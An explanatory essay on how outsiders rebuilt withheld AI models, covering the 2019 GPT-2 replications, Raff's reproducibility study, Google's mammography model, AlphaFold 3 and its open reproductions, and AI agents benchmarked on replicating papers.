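Dropout switches off a random share of a network's internal values, often a tenth, at each training step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Its effect can be modest. Thomas trained two otherwise similar models, each about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and the one with dropout had a perplexity of about 32.4 on unseen web text, against 30.6 for the one without. But those models were trained on their text only once. Dropout helps most when a model is trained on the same text many times and might start memorising it, and GPT-2 was probably trained on WebText more than once.

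The optimizer is the rule that turns each batch's errors into changes to the weights. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. A gradient gives the direction and strength of the correction a weight needs. For the full GPT-2, the weights, gradients and two averages would take about 25 gigabytes at four bytes a number, not counting the intermediate results of processing text. Leahy could not fit this onto his processors, even with two-byte numbers. Adafactor saves memory by summarising the squares. For a grid of 1,600 by 6,400 weights, Adam stores about 10 million averages of squares, while Adafactor stores one for each row and one for each column, or 8,000. The summary is an approximation, so the two optimizers change the weights differently.

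The number of passes through the text is the guess that most affects how much compute a replication needs. Thomas estimated that OpenAI made about 42 passes through WebText, based on a third party's report, which gave 60 passes for an equivalent run on its own dataset. If WebText's 40 gigabytes are roughly 10 billion tokens, 42 passes come to 420 billion. Thomas calls these numbers shaky. A replicator who assumed a single pass would use about a fortieth as much compute.

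Gokaslan and Cohen avoided most of this guessing by starting from the training code of a working model, Grover, which writes news articles. Grover's makers had published the code in May 2019. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained in *OpenGPT-2* that they changed it to match GPT-2's training objective and left the hyperparameters largely alone, because Grover had been trained on a similarly large body of text. This was safer than choosing each value separately, although it made the rebuilt model partly a copy of Grover. Leahy did most of his work in April and May, so the Grover code came too late to help him much.

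### Rebuilding the data

Both teams had to make their own version of WebText. Gokaslan and Cohen started from Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit posts, and took the links with more than three up-votes. (Radford and colleagues had written "at least 3 karma", so read literally the two rules disagree about links with exactly three.) They then made the following choices:

- They dropped links to videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text.
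- They removed Wikipedia pages, as OpenAI had, because many test sets draw on Wikipedia.
- They extracted the text with Newspaper and kept only what a language-detection program classed as English.
- They broke each document into overlapping five-token sequences, compared documents by how many sequences they shared, and removed those with a similarity above 0.5.
- They removed documents shorter than 128 tokens, which tended to be less coherent.

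They published the result as OpenWebText. A guide to the dataset on Mintlify, a documentation site, lists 8,013,769 documents and about 9 billion tokens. OpenAI had described WebText as slightly over 8 million documents, so the totals agree well, but the two collections could still contain different pages. Gokaslan and Cohen could not find out whether their filters matched OpenAI's.

Gokaslan and Cohen found one mismatch between OpenWebText and WebText after they had finished. OpenAI's May release included part of WebText, and the documents they examined, about 260,000 in all, ranged from 40 to 1,024 tokens. OpenWebText had a minimum of 128 tokens and no maximum. It therefore lacked WebText's shortest documents, but the difference in maximum length may not be real. GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at once, and OpenAI may have cut the published documents to that length without cutting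 the training text. Gokaslan and Cohen reported the mismatch in their post but did not say how much it affected the model.

Leahy's Reddit links were also newer than OpenAI's, and he discarded only texts shorter than about 20 tokens. He took what he called "artistic freedom" with how the model read the texts, and for 70 per cent of the time his program supplied only those at least 512 tokens long. He saw little reason to hold back text for testing, so he trained on all the long texts, though he forgot to include the test portion of the shorter ones. That left him without a clean way to measure progress on text from the same source.

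When a developer has published even a small sample of its training text, a replicator should compare the rebuilt data with it before training. Comparing document lengths takes minutes. If the developer has also released a small model, the replicator can do a more thorough test by measuring that model's perplexity on both the rebuilt data and the sample. If the two values are very different, the collections contain different kinds of text, or the replicator has cleaned them differently.

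### Testing the pipeline on a small model

Leahy had a warning before he announced his result. He had also trained a version of the smallest GPT-2, and he wrote that it was weaker than OpenAI's. Since OpenAI had released its weights for that size in February, he could have used them to find out what was wrong, in three stages:

1. Load OpenAI's small weights into his own network code and compare its output with that of OpenAI's sampling code on the same text. If the probabilities differ, the network code has an error.
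2. Run those weights through his own evaluation code. If the perplexity on WikiText-103 is far from the published 37.50, the evaluation differs from OpenAI's.
3. Train a small model on his own data with his own settings, and test it beside OpenAI's. If the first two checks have passed, any gap must come from the data, the settings or the training code.

He could then have tested his guesses one at a time. A model of this size needs about a twelfth of the full model's compute for the same amount of text. Adam would have needed only about 2 gigabytes of memory, so he could have trained one copy with Adam and one with Adafactor to see how much worse the substitution made the model. He had also trained a model he called PrettyBig, slightly larger than the next GPT-2 size, which OpenAI released in May. Comparing PrettyBig with that release would have given some idea of whether the gap grew with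 size.

A small model can't expose every fault. Adafactor was needed only because the full model was so large, and OpenAI tuned the learning rate separately for each size. Karpathy learned from a later project that settings tuned on small models do not always transfer to larger ones. So a small model that matches the original is only moderately good evidence that a large one will match too, but one that falls short is a strong reason not to start the large run.

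The comparison needs a measure that distinguishes small models. *gpt2-124m-ckpt*, the web page for a recent rebuild of the smallest GPT-2, lists results on five multiple-choice tests. The rebuilt model scored slightly higher than OpenAI's on three and slightly lower on two, but on most of the tests neither model did clearly better than chance. Their perplexity on WikiText-103 differed clearly, at 34.4 for the rebuilt model and 25.4 for OpenAI's.

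Differences in training time also make the results harder to compare. *How I (almost) replicated OpenAI's GPT-2 (124M version)* (2020) describes a small model that reached a perplexity of 21 on OpenWebText after about an eighth as many training steps as OpenAI's model, which scored 17. The shorter run could account for the whole gap, or a mistake in the settings could account for part of it. The test also somewhat favoured the rebuilt model if it was trained on OpenWebText and OpenAI's on WebText.

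### Training at full size on Google's computers

Leahy trained his largest model for about a week on 512 Google TPU v3 cores, twice as many as Hugging Face lists for OpenAI's run. Google could take the machine back at any moment, and the run was interrupted several times. Leahy had never used TPUs or a Transformer before, and he estimated that he spent about 200 hours on the project. He paid 600 to 800 euros himself to build the dataset, test the code and run experiments. Google gave him free computing power that he valued at about $43,000.

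Gokaslan and Cohen estimated that training their model once cost about $50,000. They used $500,000 worth of free compute from Google because they trained ten models, trying a slightly different approach each time, such as a change to the dataset. The first model was the best. Their post originally gave the $500,000 figure, and a reader asked whether "you can too" applied only to people with a spare half million dollars. Gokaslan and Cohen removed the figure because they thought it was misleading. Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of the compute had been wasted, and that someone who trained only once and could wait over a month might do it for under $10,000.

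Both figures are accurate, but one is the cost of a single run and the other is the cost of all ten. Someone who already knew the right settings would have needed only one run. Gokaslan and Cohen did not know them, so Google paid for nine more attempts, which did not improve on the first. They could have tried at least some of those changes more cheaply on small models.

The compute came through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a Google programme that gave researchers free use of TPUs. Leahy first received older processors without enough memory for the full model, and had more or less given up when the programme's staff emailed to ask what he thought of the hardware. He sent detailed comments, and they asked whether he was writing anything up. He replied that he was trying to build GPT-2 but would need a whole TPU pod, a large group of linked processors, and they gave him one. Gokaslan and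 Cohen applied through the website without success, then reached the head of the programme through someone at their university.

Leahy thought somebody at Google found it all funny and wanted to see what would happen. Gokaslan's explanation was commercial, and Shevlane finds it more convincing. Code for training a large model has to suit the hardware, and in early 2019 it was much easier to train a model of GPT-2's size on TPUs than on graphics processors from Google's competitor Nvidia. Every published model trained on TPUs was an advertisement for this advantage, and a company that wanted to build on the code would have to rent TPUs from Google. Nvidia had the same incentive, and in August 2019 it published code for training an 8.3-billion-parameter model of the same kind on its own chips, without releasing the model.

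Nobody at Google confirmed this to Shevlane, but it fits how the programme's staff behaved. They were happy to help Gokaslan and Cohen but asked the pair to release the model quietly, because Leahy's announcement had attracted more attention than the staff wanted. The two replications were independent of OpenAI but not of the industry, since neither team could easily have paid for the work and a company with no hardware to sell might have had less reason to sponsor it.

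### Evaluating with shared code

Leahy announced his model before he had measured it properly. He admitted in *Addendum*, a later post, that he had let training and test text mix and used metrics whose mathematics he did not understand. The sample texts he had published came from a checkpoint about halfway through training. He had assumed the model would be as good as GPT-2 because his hardware was at least equal to OpenAI's and his code followed the paper as closely as he could.

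OpenAI then helped him evaluate it. The first two rows below show the perplexities he reported afterward on WikiText2 (a small set of Wikipedia articles), LAMBADA (passages whose last word depends on the wider context) and PTB, or Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper text). The last row shows what Radford and colleagues had reported for the smallest GPT-2.

| Model | WikiText2 | LAMBADA | PTB |
|---|---|---|---|
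| Full GPT-2 | 18.67 | 8.63 | 36.51 |
| Leahy's full-size model | 43.79 | 109.47 | 202.29 |
| Smallest GPT-2 | 29.41 | 35.13 | 65.85 |

Leahy's model had about twelve times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 and did worse on all three tests. He concluded that its text was probably less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2's and decided not to release it.

Leahy blamed his training setup and hyperparameters, and thought he had found faults that would be easy to fix. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and had probably left out some important optimizer settings. Leahy did not train the model again, so neither explanation was tested. Judging by Thomas's small models, the gap is much too large for dropout alone to explain. Because Leahy had changed the optimizer, the data and the choice of passages all at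 once, his scores can't show which change made the model worse. They are also very weak evidence against OpenAI's claims.

Gokaslan and colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. According to Shevlane, their results were generally slightly worse than those of the full GPT-2 and better than those of the 774-million-parameter version. This supports OpenAI's paper, because two students with different data and borrowed settings came close to the published scores. The main doubt is about the measurements, because Gokaslan and colleagues did not know exactly how OpenAI had run its tests, and differences in test procedure can produce a small gap between two models.

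The test procedure can greatly affect a model's measured perplexity. Radford and colleagues reported 37.50 on WikiText-103 for the smallest GPT-2, while *gpt2-124m-ckpt* gives 25.4 for OpenAI's model of the same size on the same dataset. One possible reason is that one figure was averaged over words and the other over tokens. Suppose a text has 1,000 words, which the model reads as 1,200 tokens, and the negative logarithms of its probabilities add up to 3,600. Dividing by words gives 3.6 and a perplexity of about 37, while dividing by tokens gives 3.0 and a perplexity of about 20. The results also depend on how the tester splits long articles and whether there is odd spacing around punctuation. A replicator who compared a rebuilt model's 34.4 with the paper's 37.50 would think it had beaten GPT-2, even though the same program gave OpenAI's model a better score of 25.4.

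For this reason a replicator should run the same evaluation program on both models. In the summer of 2019 outsiders could not do that with the full GPT-2, and Leahy got a direct comparison only because OpenAI helped. But scores had been published for every size, so others could run the smaller, released versions, see how far their results differed from the paper's, and allow for a similar difference at full size.

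Shared code can still contain mistakes. Thomas ran the instruction test on rebuilt models and OpenAI's with a program meant to train each model until its loss on unseen examples began to rise, then restore the weights from just before the rise. But the program saved a reference to the weights instead of a copy, so the saved weights kept changing during training and restoring them did nothing. After Thomas fixed this and made the program use more of the unseen examples, one rebuilt model moved from eleventh place to third, though a corrected dropout setting may explain part of the change. OpenAI's two models stayed first and second. Including an original model in the comparison gives the tester something to check the repaired program against, though it does not prevent such errors.

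### Asking the original authors

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published his announcement, and the next day he was on a video call with Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, and a couple of the GPT-2 paper's authors. Gokaslan and Cohen asked the paper's authors several times for details of the model and the evaluation, but got no reply.

Leahy's deadline, rather than the questions, may explain most of the difference. He had announced that he would publish his weights on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to, which gave OpenAI an urgent reason to talk to him. In general, a developer that withholds a model to keep others from having one has a reason not to help them build it. It has less reason to refuse help with evaluation, since a test script does not improve a rebuilt model.

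Questions are easy to send, so a replicator should send them as soon as the list of settings shows what is missing, rather than after the model is finished. Useful questions can be answered in a line, such as what the peak learning rate was, how many training steps were run, or whether perplexity is per word or per token. If no answer comes, the replicator can at least publish the questions. Gokaslan and colleagues wrote only that they had tried several times to clarify details of the evaluation and the model, so readers could not tell which details were in doubt.

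The developer's account of a replication needs checking as well. In November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that students in Munich and at Brown had "replicated GPT-2", months after OpenAI had helped establish that the Munich model was much worse. They were discussing how many people could build such models and whether those people would publish them, so the difference may not have seemed important. A reader who took the sentence as evidence that both teams had confirmed GPT-2's scores would be wrong about the Munich team.

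### What rebuilding costs now

The cost of training a model of this kind has fallen steeply since 2019. The figures below are for single runs, except Leahy's, which is his estimate for the whole project.

| Date | Model | Hardware and time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Leahy's full-size model | 512 TPU v3 cores, about a week | About $43,000 |
| August 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen's full-size model | Google TPUs | About $50,000 |
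| May 2024 | Karpathy's copy of the smallest GPT-2 | 8 Nvidia A100 chips, 90 minutes | $20 |
| July 2024 | Karpathy's copy of the full GPT-2 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips, 24 hours | $672 |
| January 2026 | Karpathy's nanochat | 8 Nvidia H100 chips, about 3 hours | $73 |

Leahy's $43,000 happens to equal Karpathy's estimate for OpenAI's own training run, but the two refer to different runs on different machines.

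Karpathy trained both 2024 models with llm.c, a program of a few thousand lines written for the purpose. The small one was trained on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text (Willison, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, 2024). At $20, cost is no reason to skip the small-model test. The July run had the full 1,558 million parameters and is the closest in the table to a cheap replication of the model OpenAI withheld. But it used newer data, and according to Best of AI's summary of Karpathy's post, *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), the program was not yet perfectly tuned and the evaluations were not comprehensive.

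The January 2026 model is further from GPT-2. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* describes how Karpathy started nanochat from an ordinary Transformer and kept whatever changes made training faster or the model better. The result has 24 layers, while GPT-2 has 48. It can process 2,048 tokens at a time, twice as many as GPT-2, though three layers in every four use only the previous 1,024. It has separate vocabulary tables for input tokens and predicted tokens, while GPT-2 uses one table for both. About 150 million additional weights feed information about each token straight into alternate layers. The position of each token is marked by a fixed calculation instead of a learned table. A newer optimizer, Muon, trains most of the weights, and the training text comes from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages.

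Karpathy's target was GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests into one number. GPT-2 scores 0.2565, and the January model scored 0.2585. By February, according to Mintlify, Karpathy had cut the training time to 2.76 hours. *Nanochat*, a guide to the code, gives a later record of 1.65 hours at a cost of about $48.

Nanochat replicated GPT-2's CORE score with a different design and different training text. Radford and colleagues claimed that a particular design, trained on WebText, would reach certain perplexities, and that larger versions would do better. A model like nanochat could reach or miss GPT-2's score whether or not that claim was true. If nanochat had fallen short, nobody would have concluded that OpenAI had misreported anything. Its developers would have changed nanochat and tried again, as Karpathy did many times.

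The $73 figure measures something different, the current cost of getting a model about as capable as GPT-2 by any method. That cost matters to a developer deciding whether withholding a model will stop others from getting the same capability, because a misuser doesn't care whether the copy is faithful. Leahy, Gokaslan and Cohen could not have aimed for Karpathy's target, which was GPT-2's score on CORE. Researchers devised CORE years after GPT-2 came out, and they could calculate that score only because OpenAI had by then released the weights.

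## Rebuilding later models, and the details that were missing

Connor Leahy and the two Brown students built models of very different quality from the same description of GPT-2, so a single attempt is weak evidence of whether a description is good enough. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) draws on a much larger sample of attempts. From 2012 to 2017, Edward Raff, of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, implemented machine learning methods from the papers describing them, mostly for a personal software library, and kept notes.

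The sample was 255 papers, the oldest from 1984. Raff never looked at the authors' code, and counted a paper as replicated if his new code confirmed at least 75 per cent of the paper's claims. By that standard, he replicated 162 papers, or 63.5 per cent. He then recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with successful replication. The table lists the ten that were. The p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least as strong if the feature were unrelated to success.

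| Feature | How it went with success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Papers that Raff could implement after one reading always succeeded | 10⁻²⁴ |
| Theory or experiment | Mainly theoretical papers did worse | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Authors' replies | 22 of 26 succeeded with a reply, 1 of 24 without | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Hyperparameters | Papers that specified them did better | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Difficulty | Methods that needed longer programs did worse | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
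| Compute | Papers needing one graphics card did better, and none needing a cluster succeeded | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pseudocode | Terse lists of steps did worse than either detailed pseudocode or none | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Topic | No paper on Bayesian methods or fairness succeeded | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Equations per page | More equations, less success | 0.004 |
| Tables per page | More tables, more success | 0.010 |

With 26 tests, one or two features would probably pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, and the last two rows are the most likely to be flukes. Raff measured readability by the number of readings needed before the implementation seemed complete, so it is close to a measure of success itself.

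The figures on replies are hard to interpret. Raff contacted authors about only 50 papers, often to ask about something unclear, and the success rate among the other 205 was 68 per cent. A reply may have supplied the missing detail, or authors who reply may also write more careful papers. Whether authors had released their code made no significant difference, which makes sense because Raff didn't read the code and releasing it doesn't make a paper's text clearer.

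Raff never replicated a paper that needed a cluster (many linked computers), despite having access to one, which is worrying for anyone checking a large withheld model. Raff suspected that such papers leave out how the machines were organised, but did not have the data to confirm it. These results are one person's record and are weighted towards that person's interests. Some of the 93 failures may also only be unfinished, since the longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off.

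### Google's breast-cancer model

In January 2020 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their AI system for reading mammograms beat radiologists in some comparisons. They did not release the trained model or the training code, which they said depended too heavily on internal tools. But they said their supplementary description was detailed enough for others to replicate the work.

Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, looked for the settings a replicator would need. The system combined three networks, which Google called the lesion, breast and case models.

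| Model | Learning rate | Learning-rate schedule | Optimizer | Momentum | Batch size | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Not given | Not given | Gradient descent, using momentum | Not given | 4 | Not given |
| Breast | 0.0001 | Given | Adam | Does not apply | Unclear | 120,000 |
| Case | Not given | Not given | Not given | Does not apply | 2 | Not given |

Google had given seven of the 16 settings that applied. It had also left out the settings for augmentation, which randomly alters training images to add variety. Haibe-Kains and colleagues asked for the code and the model. If Google could not share the patient data, they wanted at least the model's predictions and the correct labels, so others could redo the statistics.

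Google's team replied in the same issue. They thanked the critics for pointing out the omissions and supplied the missing settings in an addendum. They added that any researcher could apply for the larger of their two datasets, which was British. The American one belonged to a hospital system and was not theirs to share.

They wrote that they withheld the code because most of it built on programs that Google had already released, and the rest moved data around and ran jobs on internal computers. They gave several reasons for withholding the model. Regulators usually class such software as a medical device, and releasing it without oversight could lead to misuse. Liability for medical AI was unsettled, and development had to remain financially sustainable. Someone might also be able to extract information about patients from the model's weights.

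The concerns about patients and medical devices are reasonable, but the argument about code is much weaker. A working training program has to contain a learning rate for each network, so publishing even untidy code would have filled most of the gaps in the table. The reply also did not address the request for predictions and labels, which would have let outsiders recompute the reported accuracy without access to the model.

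After the addendum, the main obstacle to replication was data, because half of the comparison used American images that nobody else could get. Some of the later evidence on AI for breast screening comes from studies that Google helped to run. Two people who signed the 2020 reply also co-wrote *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, in which Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested such a system with British hospitals and universities.

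### AlphaFold 3 without code or weights

Proteins are chains that fold into shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the chain's sequence. DeepMind released the model's code and weights, and other scientists built many tools on them. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind developed with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs.

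*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, *Nature*, 8 May 2024) describes a model that works in two stages. First, a stack of 48 layers builds a table that records how each pair of units in the complex seems to relate. A diffusion module then starts from random positions for all the atoms and uses the table to remove the randomness step by step. To train this module, the program shifts the atoms of a known structure by random amounts and has the module predict their true positions.

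The description was far fuller than OpenAI's for GPT-2. The supplement contained pseudocode (an outline of each algorithm, partway between prose and a program), network diagrams and tables of hyperparameters. The experimental training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive, with a cut-off of 30 September 2021. The developers also added structures predicted by an earlier AlphaFold, which trained the new model not to predict false shapes for the floppy parts of proteins.

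DeepMind released neither code nor weights for AlphaFold 3, only a website that made predictions. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reported that the model correctly predicted 76 per cent of interactions between proteins and small molecules, against 52 per cent for the best earlier software (Kahn, 2024, *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes*). The test, PoseBusters, has 428 complexes. A prediction counts as correct if the root-mean-square distance between the predicted and true positions of the small molecule's atoms is less than 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre).

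Outsiders could not repeat this test on the website, which accepted only a short list of small molecules. At first, it also allowed only ten predictions a day. Abramson and colleagues had used 8,856 complexes in their general evaluation, so at that rate a single user would have needed almost two and a half years to run each one once. Users could still run smaller checks. In *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, Elofsson tested the website on the targets of a structure-prediction contest.

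Within a week, ten scientists had sent *Nature* a protest letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues wrote that turning the pseudocode into a program of similar quality would take months, and that nobody could be sure of validating the result with such restricted access. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. He had told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and did not get to see the revised version before it appeared, according to *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, a report in the biotechnology magazine GEN. By the end of May, more than 1,000 people had signed the letter.

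Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal's policy was to help make code available on reasonable request, but that it allowed exceptions, for instance over biosecurity. In such cases, she said, authors could provide pseudocode instead. A *Nature* editorial added that companies now fund most research and publish little of it in journals, so journals should work with them. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University, told GEN that this amounted to a double standard, because *Nature* expects academics to provide their code.

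The editorial has a point, since a company that can't publish on its own terms may publish nothing. But Wankowicz and colleagues thought the paper disclosed too little for a journal, though enough for a company website, so they weren't asking DeepMind to keep its results secret.

Biosecurity does not explain the decision well either. John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, told reporters that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and found that the benefits far outweighed the added risk. He may have meant only the risk of a website. Still, by 16 May, after more than 500 scientists had signed the letter, the developers had promised to release the weights to academics within six months. Isomorphic was already using the model to look for drugs with Eli Lilly and Novartis, and the website's limits protected that business.

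### The November release and its terms

DeepMind put the code on GitHub on 11 November 2024, as The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) recorded, and *Nature* attached a short *Addendum* to the paper. The code runs the model but cannot train it. Researchers have to request the weights through a form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, which sets these conditions:

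- Only non-commercial organisations may use the weights or the predictions, and Google decides at its sole discretion who gets access.
- Recipients may not share the weights outside their organisation. Each copy contains an identifier tied to the request.
- Nobody may use the predictions to train a similar model.

At first, the code was for non-commercial use only. By June 2026 Google DeepMind had put it under a licence that allows commercial use, but the terms for the weights had not changed since November 2024.

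University scientists could now run AlphaFold 3 on their own tests, but companies that had built rival models could not. These companies had the most money for replication, yet they had to compare their models with AlphaFold 3's published scores or rely on tests by others.

The release also left a problem with checking the headline score. PoseBusters consists of structures released in 2021 or later, and AlphaFold 3's standard training data ran to September 2021, so the two could overlap. To avoid this, Abramson and colleagues trained a separate model with a cut-off two years earlier and used it for the PoseBusters result. Someone who runs the standard model on the same 428 complexes is testing different weights, and the training data for those weights may have included some of the answers.

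### The open versions of AlphaFold 3

Several teams had started rebuilding the model from its description months before the code came out. They soon found mistakes in it. In September 2024 Ligo Biosciences, a start-up, published a partial implementation and a list of places where the pseudocode seemed wrong. One was the formula that decides how much each training example counts. If *t* is the amount of noise added to the atoms and *s* is a constant, set to 16, the supplement gave the weight as

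(t² + s²) / (t + s)²

The standard formula, from an earlier paper on diffusion models, multiplies *t* and *s* in the denominator where this one adds them:

(t² + s²) / (t × s)²

The standard formula gives an example with noise of 1 about 250 times as much weight as one with noise of 100, while the printed formula gives it only 1.2 times as much. Errors are naturally small when there is little noise, so without the extra weight, training does little to improve fine details such as the distances between bonded atoms. A replicator who followed the supplement exactly could have ended up with a worse model and no error message. Ligo's team caught the mistake because they knew the standard method. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, also reported correcting typographical errors and settling ambiguous steps in its own version.

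The table compares the four best-known open versions.

| Model | Developer | First release | Difference from AlphaFold 3 | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a start-up | September 2024 | Can use a protein language model in place of related sequences | Weights and code to run them |
| Boltz-1 | Researchers at MIT | November 2024 | Similar design, about a quarter of the training compute | Weights, training code and data |
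| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 | Close copy with corrections | Weights and training code |
| OpenFold3 | OpenFold Consortium, a group of laboratories and companies | October 2025, as a preview | Aims at an exact copy | Weights, training code and data |

Chai Discovery reported 77 per cent on PoseBusters, one point above AlphaFold 3, four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. The Boltz team also described their accuracy as equal to AlphaFold 3's. Other developers were more cautious. *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* (2025) said that RosettaFold-3, another open model, narrowed the gap between AlphaFold 3 and the open versions, so its developers evidently thought a gap remained. OpenFold (2025) listed full parity with AlphaFold 3 as a goal it had yet to reach. These statements can all be true, because a model may match the original on small molecules and trail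 it on antibodies or RNA.

ByteDance compared three of the models in *Protenix-Mini+* (2025). Protenix scored highest on four of six measures and Boltz-1 on the other two. Chai-1 was last on four. Most of the differences were small. On the first measure, for example, the three models scored 0.830, 0.840 and 0.837. ByteDance was evaluating its own model, Protenix, but it did report the two measures on which Protenix lost to Boltz-1.

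In February 2026 ByteDance released Protenix-v1, a model with 368 million parameters. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports that the company called it the first open model to outperform AlphaFold 3 across diverse tests with the same data cut-off, model size and computing budget per prediction. Those conditions matter because a later cut-off could put test structures into the training data, and a bigger budget allows more attempts from which to choose the best. Abramson and colleagues had found that their own antibody predictions kept improving up to 1,000 random starts. ByteDance released a second version in April.

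In March the OpenFold Consortium released its training data and evaluation scripts, and described OpenFold3 as competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most kinds of complex. The Boltz team had moved on in 2025 to Boltz-2, which also predicts how strongly a small molecule binds. AlphaFold 3 still had no public training code, as Drug Discovery Online (2025) noted, so researchers who wanted to retrain a model of this kind had to use one of the reproductions.

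The best evidence that the teams built the same design is the package *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package*. It converts seven models of this family into AlphaFold 3's file format and runs them all with one program, a branch of DeepMind's code. The conversion would fail for a fundamentally different network, though it would still work for one with small departures from the design. A university researcher can also use the package to give every model the same input, which removes one common source of false differences.

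So the description of AlphaFold 3 was enough to rebuild the model, despite its errors. It helped greatly that the experimental data was public and that replicators could generate the rest of the data with the earlier AlphaFold, whose weights anyone could download. The main obstacle was compute. Replication also required people who knew the field well enough to notice errors such as a plus sign where a multiplication sign belonged.

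### IsoDDE and the end of the description

In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a system for designing drugs, and reported that it more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of proteins with small molecules. The company's 27-page technical report gives many scores but almost no detail about the method, so outsiders can't count IsoDDE's parameters, list its hyperparameters or check its pseudocode for mistakes.

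Researchers can still check part of the comparison by running AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 on the same public test to see whether they score as badly as Isomorphic reported. If they do, that confirms the baseline, but IsoDDE's own score would still rest only on the company's report. A different model that reached the same score would leave the original developer's claims untested, as Karpathy's nanochat did.

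Isomorphic did not present AlphaFold 3's successor as a peer-reviewed paper, so it did roughly what the scientists who protested in 2024 had said a company should do. It is hard to call that a win for them, because they got a description of AlphaFold 3 that others could use to rebuild the model, but no such description of the successor.

### When compute, data or settings are missing

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learns board games by playing against itself, so a replicator needs only the rules and many processors, not data. Facebook's researchers rebuilt the Go version as ELF OpenGo and published it in 2019. They ran 2,000 graphics processors for nine days, during which the program played about 20 million games against itself. It then beat top professional players 20–0. DeepMind's papers had left out some constants for the search that picks moves, so the team chose their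 own. These omissions were a smaller obstacle than compute, which kept most others from trying. The result strongly supports DeepMind's claim that the method reaches superhuman play. It can't show whether ELF OpenGo is as strong as AlphaZero, because AlphaZero was not available to play against.

DeepMind described Flamingo, a model that answers questions about images, in 2022. It was difficult to rebuild because DeepMind had trained it on private collections of web pages and captioned pictures. In 2023 a group led from the University of Washington used public collections to build OpenFlamingo, in sizes from 3 to 9 billion parameters. Across seven datasets, these models averaged between 80 and 89 per cent of the scores of the matching Flamingo models. The different data is an obvious possible cause of the shortfall. Another is the choice of language models, because DeepMind had built Flamingo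 on its Chinchilla models, which it had also withheld, and the group had to use others. The group did not attempt the largest Flamingo, with 80 billion parameters, which had produced the headline results.

Missing details made it hard to rebuild Titans, an architecture that Google researchers proposed at the end of 2024. Titans has a memory module whose weights keep changing while the model reads, and Google reported that it could handle texts of more than 2 million tokens. In October 2025, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri published a small reimplementation, *Titans Revisited*, and complained that Google had released no code and that its description was ambiguous. They tested their version on filling in missing words, forecasting time series and recommending products. Adding the memory module consistently improved results over attention alone, but the whole system did not always beat established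 methods, which they blamed on the way it splits its input into chunks.

This is decent evidence that the memory module is useful. It is weak evidence against Google's other results, because the team may have misread the ambiguous description and none of the three tasks involved anything close to 2 million tokens.

### AI agents as replicators

These cases required a lot of skilled labour. Leahy put in about 200 hours, and Raff's study took years of spare-time programming. AI agents, language models that can write and run programs on their own, can now do a good part of that work.

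OpenAI's PaperBench, published in April 2025, measures how well AI agents can replicate published research. It gives an agent one of 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference and asks it to write all the code from scratch and run the experiments, without using the original code. The 20 replications are graded on 8,316 separate requirements. The best agent at the time, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6 per cent.

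Scores on a lighter version of the test, which grades the code without running it, rose quickly. The best agent in OpenAI's original tests scored about 43 per cent, and in December 2025 a University of Hong Kong team reported 73.5 per cent for its system DeepCode. Reproducing results with a paper's original code is easier. CORE-Bench tests this, and the Princeton researchers behind it declared it solved that same month, after an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95 per cent. Models have improved considerably since then, so these figures are best read as lower bounds on what agents can do in late 2026.

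PaperBench makes replication easier by giving each agent a note that clarifies points the paper left unclear. The 20 papers' authors also helped write the grading criteria, so in Raff's terms, every author had replied. An agent working on a withheld model usually has no such note and has to guess the learning rate, as Leahy did.

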